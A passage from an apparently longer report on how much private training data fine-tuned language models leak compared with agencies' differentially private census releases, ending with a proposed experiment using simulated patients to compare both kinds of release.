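When an agency adds noise to a single count, ε determines the amount of noise, which determines what an attacker can learn. Leakage is harder to predict from ε with DP-SGD, because many combinations of batch size, training steps, learning rate and noise give the same ε, and the resulting models can leak very differently.

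Hu, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 models on profiles of invented authors, then asked them questions such as which genre an author writes in. They tried 60 combinations of settings at each ε and kept only the models that achieved at least 90% of the best improvement in prediction. At ε = 8, some of these models named the genre of more than 80% of the authors, while others learned almost none. The spread grew with ε, model size and the amount of paraphrased data.

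Their results are consistent with the guarantee. The dataset in that example contained four paraphrased versions of the original profiles, but the ε covered single records. For an author whose genre appeared in four records, the limit was at least ε = 32, which rules out almost nothing. The models all stayed below that limit, by different amounts.

A hospital therefore cannot test one model at ε = 8 and assume that another at ε = 8, or even ε = 4, leaks no more. In the benchmark by Marek and colleagues, the AUROC at ε = 8 ranged from 0.57 to 0.98 depending on the training method and the dataset, although the doubts about their attack apply here too. Comparing a model's ε with an agency's is even harder, since the announced ε of the 2020 census file made its protection look much weaker than it was.

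### A guide to direction, not to size

The agencies' experience is a good guide to the direction of most effects. A hospital can expect trouble if it only removes names, and more risk if it tunes a given training method for greater accuracy. It can also expect its tests to become outdated sooner than it would like. The rule about unusual people is less reliable, because ordinary patients' notes can leak too.

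The census record is a poor guide to how much a fine-tuned model will leak. The best attack on the first SIPP file found the right record for about 1% of people, but there is no way to convert that figure into the chance that a model will mention Varga's antidepressant. Even results from one model do not carry over to another. After direct fine-tuning on the same records, Qwen was roughly 6,000 times as likely as gpt-oss-20b to name a drug that appeared once in the training data, so no census figure could have predicted both results.

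### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have made both kinds of release from one set of records and attacked them in the same way. Mitchell and colleagues came closest, but they compared two ways of releasing text and did not include a table. They ran the same attack on a fine-tuned model and on the emails it generated. With access to the model, the attack perfectly identified canaries generated at a temperature of 2 when there were ten copies of each. With only the synthetic emails, it detected about a third of them.

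A fuller experiment could use simulated patients, whose histories software can write out both as rows in a table and as notes:

1. Put half of the patients in the training data and keep the rest out, with all of one patient's notes on the same side.
2. Make a synthetic table from the rows with an agency's method, and synthetic notes from the text. Fine-tune a target model on the notes.
3. Give the attacker the same facts about each patient in every test, such as age, occupation and the date of a visit.
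4. Ask the same two questions of each release: whether the patient was in the data, and which medicine the patient took.
5. Score all the releases at the same false positive rate, and report unusual patients and those with many notes separately.
6. Measure how much useful information each release preserves, so that an empty table does not win by revealing nothing.

A table row can be turned into a sentence, so the same kind of attack could be used on both the table and the notes. The held-out group would have to be large, because at a false positive rate of 0.1%, 1,000 patients would produce one false alarm on average, too few to measure the rate, while 10,000 would produce ten. The team could also repeat the experiment with one ε per patient for every release.

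The experiment would need several datasets and several target models. If the ratio of the table's leakage to the model's were fairly constant, a hospital could use the agencies' measurements to estimate its own risk. If the ratio varied as much as the results for Qwen and gpt-oss-20b did, each hospital would have to measure every release itself.
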